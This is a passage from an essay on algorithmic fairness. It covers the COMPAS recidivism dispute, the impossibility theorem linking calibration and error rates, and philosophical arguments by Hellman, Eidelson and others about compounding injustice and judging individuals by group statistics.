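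None of this shows that the employer is acting rightly. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, describe the subject as a set of information problems that can lead rational people to unfair outcomes without any intent to discriminate. Showing that a rational decision is also fair takes a further argument. Lever (2016), in *Statistical Discrimination*, reports one from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who sees nothing obviously wrong with relying on statistics when more detailed evidence is unavailable or too hard to get. He thinks that if a particular case is wrong, something else must make it wrong. If an employer won't hire women of childbearing age because they may go on maternity leave, he locates the wrong in a system that makes women alone pay for pregnancies, rather than in the inference. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended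 generalizations on similar lines. Lever is less comfortable, because good statistics are hard to produce and many people who rely on them can't judge their quality.

### The benefits claimed

The most direct benefit of accuracy is fewer mistakes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It scores men and women on the same scale of 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, more than 60% of the men with a score of 7 reoffended, but fewer than half of the women with that score did. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. A court that used the same cutoff for everyone would therefore detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men it released. If the court took sex into account, it could detain fewer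 people without an increase in crime. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

The case for accuracy is perhaps easiest to accept in medicine. Suppose a test detects 90% of the cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. In a group where 10% of people have the disease, a positive result means a 67% chance of having it. In a group where 1% have it, the same result means a 15% chance. A treatment with serious side effects could make sense for a patient in the first group and be a bad idea for one in the second. A doctor who ignored the difference in order to treat patients alike would give some of them the wrong treatment.

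The medical case is persuasive partly because doctor and patient want the same thing. In lending or policing, a more accurate prediction may help the bank or the court while harming the person it concerns, so it is harder to show that accuracy benefits that person.

A third claim is that accurate systems leave less room for human prejudice. A risk score should be compared with the judge or recruiter who would otherwise decide alone. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) cites research going back to 1954 showing that statistical tools tend to predict better than professionals, and argues that bad headlines are not a reason to abandon these tools. Complex software may add little to this advantage, though. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) notes Dressel and Farid's finding that a model with only two inputs, age and number of past arrests, does about as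 well as COMPAS.

### The COMPAS dispute

The main statistical objection to the accuracy view came from a dispute over this program. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists obtained the scores of everyone the program had assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept only those assessed before trial, and looked up which of them had a new arrest within two years. They treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and scores above 4 as higher risk. "Reoffended" in the table means a new arrest, which is an imperfect measure of crime.

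| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher rating, did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low rating, reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Higher rating, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of people with a higher rating who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

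The false positive rate for black defendants is about 45 percent (805 of the 1,795 who did not reoffend), nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low rating, is higher for white defendants. COMPAS does not use race as an input.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias. The company, which sold COMPAS, relied on the comparison in the last row of the table, where the groups have similar rates of reoffending and the rate for black defendants is if anything slightly higher. This similarity is called predictive parity. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

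Both sides' arithmetic was correct. The journalists counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had a higher rating, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with a higher rating reoffended.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that a mistake in building the dataset inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap in those rates that started the argument remains.

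Differences in criminal record explain only part of that gap. Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, past offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. She also showed that if a high rating added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would never reoffend, black defendants would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white ones.

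### Why the error rates differ

An invented example shows how a score can be calibrated and still have unequal error rates. Suppose a score has two levels, and in both groups, 70% of people with the high score and 10% of those with the low score go on to have the outcome. The score is calibrated because these rates are the same in both groups. But the groups have different base rates, 40% and 25%, so half of the first group must get the high score, compared with a quarter of the second.

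| Per 1,000 people | First group (base rate 40%) | Second group (base rate 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| High score, outcome | 350 | 175 |
| High score, no outcome | 150 | 75 |
| Low score, outcome | 50 | 75 |
| Low score, no outcome | 450 | 675 |
| False positive rate | 150 / 600 = 25% | 75 / 750 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 50 / 400 = 12.5% | 75 / 250 = 30% |

Among people who will not have the outcome, those in the first group are two and a half times as likely to get the high score as those in the second, even though the high score indicates the same chance of the outcome in both groups. The first group has more high scores, and so more mistaken ones. It also has fewer people who will not have the outcome, so a larger share of them get a mistaken high score.

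Chouldechova put the relationship into one equation. Let *p* be the base rate, FPR and FNR the two error rates, and PPV the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with a high score who have the outcome (70% in the example):

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and a share 1 − FNR of them get a high score. For every correct high score there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, so the number of false positives is *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, which for the first group is 0.667 × 0.429 × 0.875, or 25%.

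Under the equation, two groups with the same PPV but different base rates can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. If we require the second group to also have a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 12.5%, its PPV falls to 54%. A high score would then mean a 70% risk in one group and 54% in the other, and a judge who knew this would have good reason to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's group.

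In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white ones, while keeping the predictive values equal, would raise the false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to about 70%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to give up equal predictive values, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

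### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result, which covers scores with any number of levels and needs no cutoff. They consider three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. Among people who have the outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.
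3. Among people who do not have the outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short argument shows why. Call the average score *y* among people with the outcome and *x* among people without it, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. Because of calibration, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

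$$p\,y+(1-p)\,x = p \quad\text{and therefore}\quad x=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

If the two groups have different base rates, *p*/(1 − *p*) differs between them, so the same *x* and *y* can satisfy the equation for both only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. In the two-level example, people with the outcome average 0.625 in the first group and 0.52 in the second, and people without it average 0.25 and 0.16.

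Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. The simplest way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal, so relaxing the conditions slightly does not solve the problem. The theorem covers risk estimates from any source, including human judges, so abandoning the software would not solve it either.

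The theorem shows only that three properties can't go together. Some writers have concluded that fair prediction is impossible, but that would follow only if fairness required all three, which the theorem doesn't show. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which property to give up. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that policy documents on AI offer little advice on how to choose between competing versions of fairness.

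The theorem also does not imply that the gaps must be as wide as they were in Broward County, because their size depends on how good the prediction is. If we improve the two-level score so that its levels correspond to risks of 90% and 5%, the two groups' false positive rates drop from 25% and 10% to 6.9% and 3.1%. Their false negative rates drop from 12.5% and 30% to 7.4% and 15.3%. Every rate falls and both gaps shrink, which is the best argument for treating better prediction as the solution. COMPAS was much less accurate than this improved score. According to ProPublica, when one person reoffended and another did not, the program ranked the pair correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

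Finally, the theorem takes the recorded outcomes as given. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour, a score can be calibrated to arrests and still misestimate the risk that someone will commit a crime.

### One cutoff for everyone

Defenders of accuracy reply that calibration and equal error rates are not equally good standards of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel start with a court deciding whether to detain someone. Detention does some harm *c*, and preventing a crime has a benefit *b*. Detention is worthwhile if the person's risk of committing a crime, multiplied by *b*, exceeds *c*, so the court should detain people whose risk is above *c*/*b*. If the benefit of preventing a violent crime is four times the harm of detention, the cutoff is 25%. Using this cutoff for everyone holds all defendants to one standard, with the same balance between safety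 and liberty.

A single cutoff will nearly always produce unequal error rates, because those rates depend on everyone above and below it. In Broward County, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. More black defendants were far above any given cutoff, which affects the false positive rate even if the court treats every borderline case identically. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the false positive rate reflects people far from the cutoff, while a court's bias would show in its decisions about people close to it.

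To equalise the false positive rates in this data, the court would have to move the cutoff to about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black ones. (The 2018 paper prints these figures with the groups swapped, but its next sentence makes the intended order clear.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would go to jail, while a black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this would hurt both groups. They say some white defendants would be jailed for no good reason, and black communities would bear most of the harm from the extra releases, since most violent crime involves people who know each other.

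They also reject the idea that a high false positive rate is a sign of poor information about a group. Their own model ranked black defendants by risk slightly better than white ones, scoring 0.76 and 0.75 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing. They could equalise the false positive rates by discarding information about black defendants until the score for that group fell to 0.57, but the court would then be detaining black defendants almost at random. Another thought experiment shows how the rate could fall without any improvement. If prosecutors started charging large numbers of low-risk black people with minor drug offences, and judges released them before trial, the false positive rate for black defendants would go down because there would be more people who don't reoffend to divide by.

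These are strong objections to equal error rates as a target, but they assume that the risk estimates are right and that a mistake does about the same harm whoever it affects. Losing a job after a week in jail may do more damage in a poor neighbourhood than in a rich one. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences could justify separate cutoffs, and so does Long. Those cutoffs would then depend on the harm done, and there is no reason to expect them to equalise error rates.

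### Marked papers and coins

The philosopher Robert Long goes further and argues that unequal false positive rates are no reason for complaint. In Long's example, a teacher marks papers from two classes. In the first class, ten papers deserve a B and twenty deserve an A. In the second, the numbers are reversed. In both classes, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives ten Bs in the first class, two of them wrong, and twenty in the second, four of them wrong. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in the first class got a B, compared with 40% in the second.

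Filbert, a student in the second class, deserved an A but got a B, and he complains that his class had four times the risk of this error. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other class, since the teacher would have marked his paper the same way. Long's argument is that if nobody in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other, nobody has a complaint of unfairness between the groups.

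Filbert's mark would indeed have been the same. But the example works only if the A papers in the second class look more like B papers than those in the first class do. Otherwise a teacher who marks both classes alike would make mistakes on the same proportion of A papers in each. That difference is a coincidence that does no harm with essays, but with defendants we would want to know why the harmless members of one group look more dangerous than the harmless members of another. The cause may be unfair, such as heavier policing where they live. Long's argument shows that the marking is not to blame, but it does not show that the cause of the resemblance is fair.

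In another of his examples, which is harder to answer, a court gives money to people at high risk of arrest to help them stay out of trouble. A defendant who is a false positive now receives a windfall. To equalize false positive rates, the court would have to refuse the money to some black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk. If equal rates were part of fairness itself, there would always be some reason to do this, and it is hard to see any.

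*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a prediction task with no social background. Each person in a population gets a random coin, marked with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The best possible way to predict each person's toss is to read the number on the coin and predict heads if it is above 0.5. Nothing about this method seems unfair to the people in either room.

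Room A has twelve people with coins marked 0.75 and eight with coins marked 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins marked 0.6 and ten with coins marked 0.4. If the tosses match the chances exactly, each room gets ten heads out of twenty, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The share of heads predictions that are correct also differs, at 75% and 60%. Of the eleven statistical tests of fairness that Hedden collected, this method passes only calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten can be a requirement of fairness.

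Hertweck's *People are not coins* (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. The number on a coin is that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on what other people with similar records did. They argue that these are morally different kinds of prediction, to which different tests of fairness may apply. Hedden concedes that rooms are not like races, because rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how the coins land. He claims only that one clear case of a fair method failing a test shows that fairness does not require passing it. That seems right for fairness in general, but it leaves open whether some of the tests matter for predictions about people.

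Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. If a bank gave everyone in a group the same score, equal to the group's base rate, the scores would be perfectly calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away black applicants and scores people only by neighbourhood. If black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But because the bank ignores income and credit history, it refuses creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas, which is close to redlining. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore defend a more demanding standard, which also requires the decision-maker to use the best information available about each person.

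### Error rates as a warning sign

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman offers the best-known defence of comparing error rates. She argues that measures such as predictive parity concern what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness concerns how we treat people. Any rule for treating people trades one kind of mistake against another, as in the maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person. She therefore compares groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the Broward County figures, there were about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants, and about 0.76 among white defendants. A court that chose those ratios deliberately would be treating the needless detention of a black person as the less serious mistake.

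However, a single cutoff can produce such ratios without anyone choosing them. In the two-level example, the first group has three false positives for every false negative and the second group has one, although the score and the cutoff are the same for both. Hellman accepts that an unequal ratio is not unfair in itself, but she regards it as an important reason to suspect unfairness. She also thinks that greater accuracy would reduce the problem, and that designers sometimes lower accuracy by leaving out race because they overestimate how far the law forbids its use.

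This puts her closer to her opponents than the debate might suggest. Hedden allows that failing one of his ten tests can be evidence of unfairness, such as a program's reliance on a proxy for race. Long adds that a high false positive rate can do harm of its own. When a large share of a neighbourhood's harmless residents are in jail, each further mistake may hurt the neighbourhood more than the last. The two sides still disagree about what to do when a program fails one of these tests. An investigation might find that the records are wrong, that the model left out useful information, or that the base rates really do differ. On the accuracy view, only the first two call for repairs to the system.

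The economist Maximilian Kasy raises a more basic objection in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024). He points out that most definitions of bias reflect the interests of whoever makes the decision. In Becker's framework, for example, a bank discriminates when it gives up profit to avoid a group, so a bank that uses its predictions to maximize profit is unbiased by definition. Kasy would instead ask how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. Corbett-Davies and Goel can answer part of this objection, since their cutoff is supposed to reflect costs and benefits to society, and they acknowledge that a bank may prefer a different cutoff. But accuracy alone doesn't determine which costs to count.

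In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, an essay for a 2026 collection, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) doubts that either side has asked the most important question. He argues that even if the journalists had found no racial gap in COMPAS, we would still have to decide whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. He considers equal error rates a useful diagnostic but thinks designers should never impose them as a constraint, a position he had already taken with Barocas and colleagues.

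Some of Narayanan's evidence nevertheless supports the case for accuracy. Companies that sell automated hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether the tools predict how well people do the job. When journalists tested one program that rates applicants from video interviews, the same video got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a program could give men and women the same average scores and error rates and still judge applicants by what appears behind them.

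## The case that accurate data can compound past injustice

Deborah Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020, final version 2024) that using a program can wrong the people it scores even if its records are correct, it uses the best information available, and its scores are calibrated in every group. In her view, if an injustice has left someone poorer, sicker or less skilled, a decision-maker who treats that person worse because of that disadvantage adds to the injustice, even when the prediction is right. On the accuracy view, by contrast, such a program needs no repair, however unequal its results.

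### Two ways injustice gets into data

Hellman uses the term "accuracy-affecting injustice" for injustice that makes data inaccurate. For example, an employer might train a hiring program on performance reviews in which managers rated women lower than men who did equally good work.

Some injustice makes people's real circumstances worse, and the data then record those circumstances correctly. If discrimination has pushed many Black workers into low-paid jobs, even an accurate list of their earnings will contain the effects of that discrimination. Hellman calls this nonaccuracy-affecting injustice. It corresponds to what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias.

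Better measurement helps only when the data are wrong. If the employer replaces the biased reviews with a fair measure of people's work, the women's ratings will rise to where they should have been. But a lender who checks a low salary more carefully will only confirm that it is low. Similarly, if a bad school left an applicant with weak skills, the better test that Phelps's formula seems to recommend will only measure those weak skills more accurately. Hellman expects errors to diminish as data collection improves, which would leave accurate records of unjust circumstances as the larger problem.

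### The argument step by step

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Injustice has left some people with less money, weaker skills or worse health than they would otherwise have.
2. These disadvantages help to predict things that lenders, employers and insurers want to know, such as who will repay a loan.
3. A decision-maker compounds an injustice by taking it, or its direct effects, as a reason for an action that makes its harm worse or more lasting.
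4. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
5. So there is a moral reason against some decisions based on accurate data, and making the data more accurate will not remove it.

Hellman's main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year than otherwise similar women, so an insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more. Leaving her abuser won't lower the price, because women who leave are at especially high risk of being killed. The abuse has already harmed her, and now it also costs her money. The insurer did not abuse her, but Hellman doesn't regard it as a bystander, because it uses the abuse to set the price. Hellman chose "compound" because it can mean a mixture, in this case of what the abuser and the insurer did, and can also mean to make a harm worse.

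Few decisions use a past wrong as openly as this. Hellman's second example is Aliyah, who went to a poor school because the state distributed money unjustly, and who lacks the skills that many employers want. An employer may turn her down for lacking those skills without knowing anything about the school. Hellman still counts this as compounding, because the employer chose which criteria to use and how much weight to give them in a society where schooling is unfair. Step 3 therefore includes the direct effects of an injustice as well as the injustice itself, since the argument would otherwise apply to very few decisions.

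In a third example, employers have discriminated against Darnell because of his race, so he earns less than he should. A lender realises that judging applicants by income will exclude many Black borrowers, so it uses machine learning to search for other predictors and finds credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have damaged Darnell's credit and his health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. The new predictors could therefore reflect the same injustice as income. Hellman thinks developers should look deliberately for predictors that avoid this. If doing so sharply reduces accuracy, that suggests the original predictions depended heavily on past injustice.

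### How strong the reason is

Step 4 claims only that there is a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. Hellman gives the example of someone whose abusive partner was himself a victim of abuse. Leaving him would add to the harm he has already suffered, and Hellman thinks this carries some weight, perhaps in favor of giving him time to get help. It does not oblige anyone to stay with a dangerous partner.

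Hellman thinks that in Amy's case the reason to avoid compounding injustice outweighs the reasons against it. The insurer could charge abuse victims the normal price and spread the cost over all its customers. But an insurer that did this alone would lose business to cheaper rivals, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary. According to a 2015 article that Hellman cites, forty-two American states had at least some protection of this kind.

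She is more cautious about jobs and loans, where the principle may make a difference only for applicants who fall just short. She also accepts that a decision-maker will rarely know for certain that an injustice caused a particular disadvantage. The decision-maker should act on the best evidence, and the reason to avoid compounding an injustice is weaker when compounding is less likely.

Hellman relies mostly on the reader's reaction to cases like Amy's to support the claim that compounding matters at all. She thinks the insurer should hesitate because it is choosing to make a bad situation worse.

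### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a bank offers $10,000 loans to people starting small businesses. It earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $8,000 when one defaults. In both group A and group B, people with savings repay 95% of the time and people without savings repay 85%. Banks once refused to lend to the grandparents of people in group B, so those grandparents built up less wealth to pass on. Without that history, group B would have the same savings as group A.

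| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with savings | 700 | 400 |
| Applicants without savings | 300 | 600 |
| Share who get a loan | 70% | 40% |
| Applicants who would repay a loan | 920 | 890 |

A bank expects to make $550 on a loan to someone with savings and to lose $350 on a loan to someone without savings, so it lends only to people with savings. Its scores are calibrated, and it applies the same cutoff to everyone.

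Of the 600 people the bank refuses in group B, 300 lack savings because their grandparents were excluded from borrowing, and so they can't borrow either. On Hellman's account, the bank has a moral reason to lend to these 300, but it can't tell which applicants they are. Lending to all 600 would cost it $210,000, more than a third of the $605,000 it expects to make on the loans it approves, and that may be too much to ask. The moral reason could more easily justify lending to an applicant with an 88% chance of repaying, on whom the bank would expect to lose only $80.

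Hellman departs from the accuracy view here. People without savings in group A have the same 85% chance of repaying, but if no injustice explains their lack of savings, the bank has no such reason to lend to them. Defenders of a single cutoff would say that applicants who pose equal risks deserve equal treatment.

Better prediction would help group B a good deal, though. If the bank could predict exactly who would repay, it would lend to 92% of group A and 89% of group B, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 3. The remaining 3 points reflect people who would default but would have repaid if their families had been able to save, so more accurate prediction cannot help them.

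### Eidelson's objections

The Harvard law professor Benjamin Eidelson agrees with Hellman that accurate decisions can be objectionable, but he disputes her explanation of why in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021). He thinks her examples persuade us because they involve other moral concerns, and that no objection to compounding injustice remains once we set those concerns aside.

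One of these is ordinary concern for people who are badly off. Amy is worse off than most of the insurer's customers through no fault of her own, and many people think we should avoid adding to such a person's burdens. This concern would apply equally if she had been hurt in an accident, and it applies whether or not the new burden is connected to the old one.

Another source of unease is what the insurer's decision expresses. By treating abuse as just another factor in pricing, the insurer can seem to accept it, especially to victims who already suspect that powerful people don't take abuse seriously. To show that this differs from compounding, Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. She loses an opportunity because of a generalization about Black candidates that holds only because of injustice to others. The decision doesn't add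 to any wrong done to her, yet it causes the same unease.

Eidelson then gives an example without the expressive element. Suppose a state decides which prisoners to release early by using a personality test that measures how prone they are to violence. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse affected his personality. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so it is not making use of the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their circumstances and equally dangerous.

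Eidelson makes the same point with an example from Hellman's earlier work, in which someone opens a business near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. Hellman says this compounds the injustice only if the newcomer opens there because of the robbery or the competitor's difficulties. Eidelson supposes that the newcomer opens branches wherever there is unmet demand. He says that holding back to let the competitor recover would be charity, and probably misdirected, since other people need the help more.

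These cases make step 3 harder to defend. Hellman could answer that the unmet demand is itself an effect of the robbery, so the newcomer has a reason to hold back, but ordinary business reasons outweigh it. That answer is consistent, but it implies a weak moral reason against a vast number of everyday transactions. If she instead says that the newcomer does nothing objectionable, she has to explain why the employer who rejects Aliyah is different, since neither of them cares where the disadvantage came from.

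The answer matters a great deal because most of the patterns that programs find are of this sort. Savings would help to predict repayment even in a perfectly just world. Eidelson's examples are criminal records, which would still predict reoffending, and employment history, which would still predict performance at work. If he is right, Hellman's argument may apply to Amy's case, but it doesn't apply to most of machine learning.

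Hellman replied in the same volume of the journal, in *Personal Responsibility in an Unjust World*. She agrees that inequality along lines such as race is harmful and that we have reason not to entrench it, but she denies that this fully explains our unease about algorithmic prediction. According to Eidelson, who quotes the reply in a footnote, she maintains that compounding an injustice is wrong whatever it expresses, and suggests that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. He answers that we should also ask whether the general principle is plausible, not just collect reactions to cases. Neither has an argument likely to persuade someone with the opposite intuition. They are fairly close on Amy's case, since Eidelson allows that the insurer may be exploiting a wrong, but much further apart on Aliyah's case and the bank's.

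The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also tries to replace Hellman's principle. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he argues that a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off explains the cases better. Suppose a bank turns Darnell down for something unrelated to discrimination, such as having just moved to a new city. Darnell is already unjustly poor, so Lippert-Rasmussen's duty counts against the refusal, while Hellman's principle does not apply. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, he adds that people can compound an injustice without disrespecting anyone. When that is still wrong, he thinks it is wrong because it violates what he calls the proportionality duty. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, describe this as a duty not to place a disproportionate disadvantage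 on a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged.

### Patterned inequality

Eidelson's own objection is more to the effect on society than to the wrong done to the person refused. He calls inequality patterned when it follows a socially important trait such as race or gender. He argues that patterned inequality does more damage than the same amount of unpatterned inequality, and that accurate selection perpetuates the pattern.

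Eidelson gives several reasons for thinking the pattern itself does damage. One is that, as Arrow pointed out, statistical discrimination can sustain itself, because members of the group may not acquire skills that nobody will credit them with. If the group's members also live near one another and rely on the same contacts, one person's setback reduces the chances of the rest. Stigma then affects how outsiders respond, which Eidelson illustrates by contrasting the public reaction to crack in Black communities with the reaction to opioids in white ones.

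Even an all-knowing employer who chose the people who would actually do the job best would maintain the pattern, because people who have had worse opportunities will on average do less well. Real predictions make matters worse, because the most capable members of a disadvantaged group often have records that suggest they will not succeed. A program that picks the applicants who look most likely to succeed therefore tends to miss them. At the invented bank, for example, group B accounts for 49% of the applicants who would repay but only 36% of those who get a loan.

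Eidelson thinks the case for reducing these inequalities would be just as strong if they had arisen without injustice. He can therefore object when employers in traditionally male fields set unnecessary height requirements that exclude many women. Hellman's principle does not cover that case, because no injustice made women shorter than men.

It does matter whether a change would help. Eidelson discusses a mortgage lender whose strict criteria exclude most Black applicants. If looser criteria led to many foreclosures, they could set back the people they were supposed to help, and his account would then favour the strict ones. In the invented example, lending to all 600 people without savings in group B would produce 510 repaid loans and 90 defaults. Whether that would weaken the pattern depends on how much the loans help the 510 who repay and how much default harms the other 90, which the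 bank's repayment figures don't measure.

Eidelson accepts a drawback of the account, which is that it gives the person refused no special complaint. The reason to help that person is that doing so improves the pattern, so the argument gives no reason to help someone equally poor whose success would not change it. Some philosophers would also question the goal of racial equality, which *The Currency of Racial Justice* (2025) calls "a strange focus for the left".

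Defenders of accuracy could also resist both Hellman and Eidelson by separating the fairness of a procedure from questions of distributive justice, as Hinsch (2026) does in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*. They could then call the bank's score fair and leave the unequal savings to governments. Hellman would answer that people have separate duties to build just institutions and to compensate for wrongs they committed or benefited from. She asks how people who have made reasonable efforts to meet those duties should treat the victims of injustice they deal with.

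### Bad luck, innocent parties and help

Hellman tests her principle on Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and then went to prison. Data suggest that having criminals in the family predicts reoffending. If nobody wronged Brett, a parole board that holds his family history against him compounds a misfortune rather than an injustice. Hellman leaves open whether that is also objectionable, and limits her claim to injustice because she is more confident about it.

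A closer comparison to Amy is a woman with an inherited heart condition who is equally likely to die this year. On Hellman's principle, only Amy has a special claim to the normal price. Anyone who thinks both women should pay the normal price needs a reason other than injustice. Extending the principle to misfortune would give both women the same claim, but it would also count against much risk-based pricing. Eidelson's concern about patterns supports the woman with the heart condition only if such conditions are concentrated in a group defined by a trait like race or gender. It gives Amy some support, since most victims of domestic abuse are women.

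The insurer had no part in the abuse, but neither Hellman nor Eidelson thinks this settles the matter. Hellman holds the insurer responsible for how it uses the abuse in setting prices, and Eidelson looks only at the effects of those prices. But the people who would pay for a different decision are innocent too. Charging Amy less would cost each of the other customers very little. Hiring Aliyah might cost a small firm a lot, and its owner could reasonably ask why the state that underfunded her school should not pay for her training.

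An accurate prediction can also help. Suppose a doctor sees the same record of abuse and offers Amy a safe place to stay. The prediction is the same, but this use of it does not make the harm worse, so it does not compound the injustice. Hellman's principle applies to particular uses of an association. In this case, deleting the abuse from Amy's records would leave her in more danger.

A program meant to help people can still compound an injustice. If a charity correctly predicts which students are most likely to graduate and gives them scholarships, Aliyah will probably miss out because of the school she went to. Hellman would object on Aliyah's behalf. Eidelson would object if most of the students who missed out with her belonged to the same disadvantaged group.

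## The case that people should not be judged by group statistics

Hellman's objection depends on an earlier injustice, and Eidelson's on a pattern of inequality that the decision would prolong. Other philosophers object to drawing conclusions about a person from statistics about a group, whatever caused the statistics. Some say we owe it to everyone to treat them as individuals. Others say a conclusion about someone can be unjustified even when the statistics make it very likely to be true.

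### A guest at the Cosmos Club

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman at the club called him over, handed him her coat-check ticket and told him to bring her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black. The philosopher Tamar Gendler, who brought the story into this debate in 2011, thought the woman had good evidence for guessing that he was an attendant.

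The guess was poor in one respect, because the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin wore a suit. Most of the Black men in the club were attendants, but very few of those in suits could have been attendants. Renée Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, points out that a person belongs to many groups with different statistics, so the woman needed some reason to think that the group she judged Franklin by was the relevant one.

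To test whether an accurate inference can be at fault, we have to give her better evidence. Suppose the attendants wore dark suits like the members', and 48 of the 50 Black men in the club that evening were attendants. A guess that a Black man there was an attendant would then be right 96% of the time, but it still seems that she shouldn't have made it.

### Treating people as individuals

The most familiar explanation is that the woman judged Franklin by his race instead of treating him as an individual. The simple form of the principle is that we should never judge people by the groups they belong to. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar principle in the Manhart pension case, which was about women's longer average lifespans.

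Frederick Schauer replies in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* that the principle may not even be plausible, because every judgment about a person rests on generalizations. Bolinger discusses a legal puzzle that illustrates this. A bus injures someone in a town where one company owns 90% of the buses, all of them blue. Most people would not hold the company liable on that figure alone, but they would be more willing to if a witness known to be right only 80% of the time had seen a blue bus. Yet we trust the testimony, which seems to be about this particular bus, only because witnesses of that kind are usually right. Job interviews and exams work the same way. If the woman had asked Franklin whether he worked at the club, she would have believed his answer because people seldom lie about such things.

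*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, by the philosopher Erin Beeghly (2018), gives a simpler example. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store sees someone in a uniform, assumes the person works there and expects help. She has judged a stranger by apparent group membership and cares about nothing else in that person's life, yet she has done nothing wrong. Beeghly calls this the problem of absurdity. A principle that forbids judging people by group membership condemns far too much, since we could hardly deal with strangers without making such judgments.

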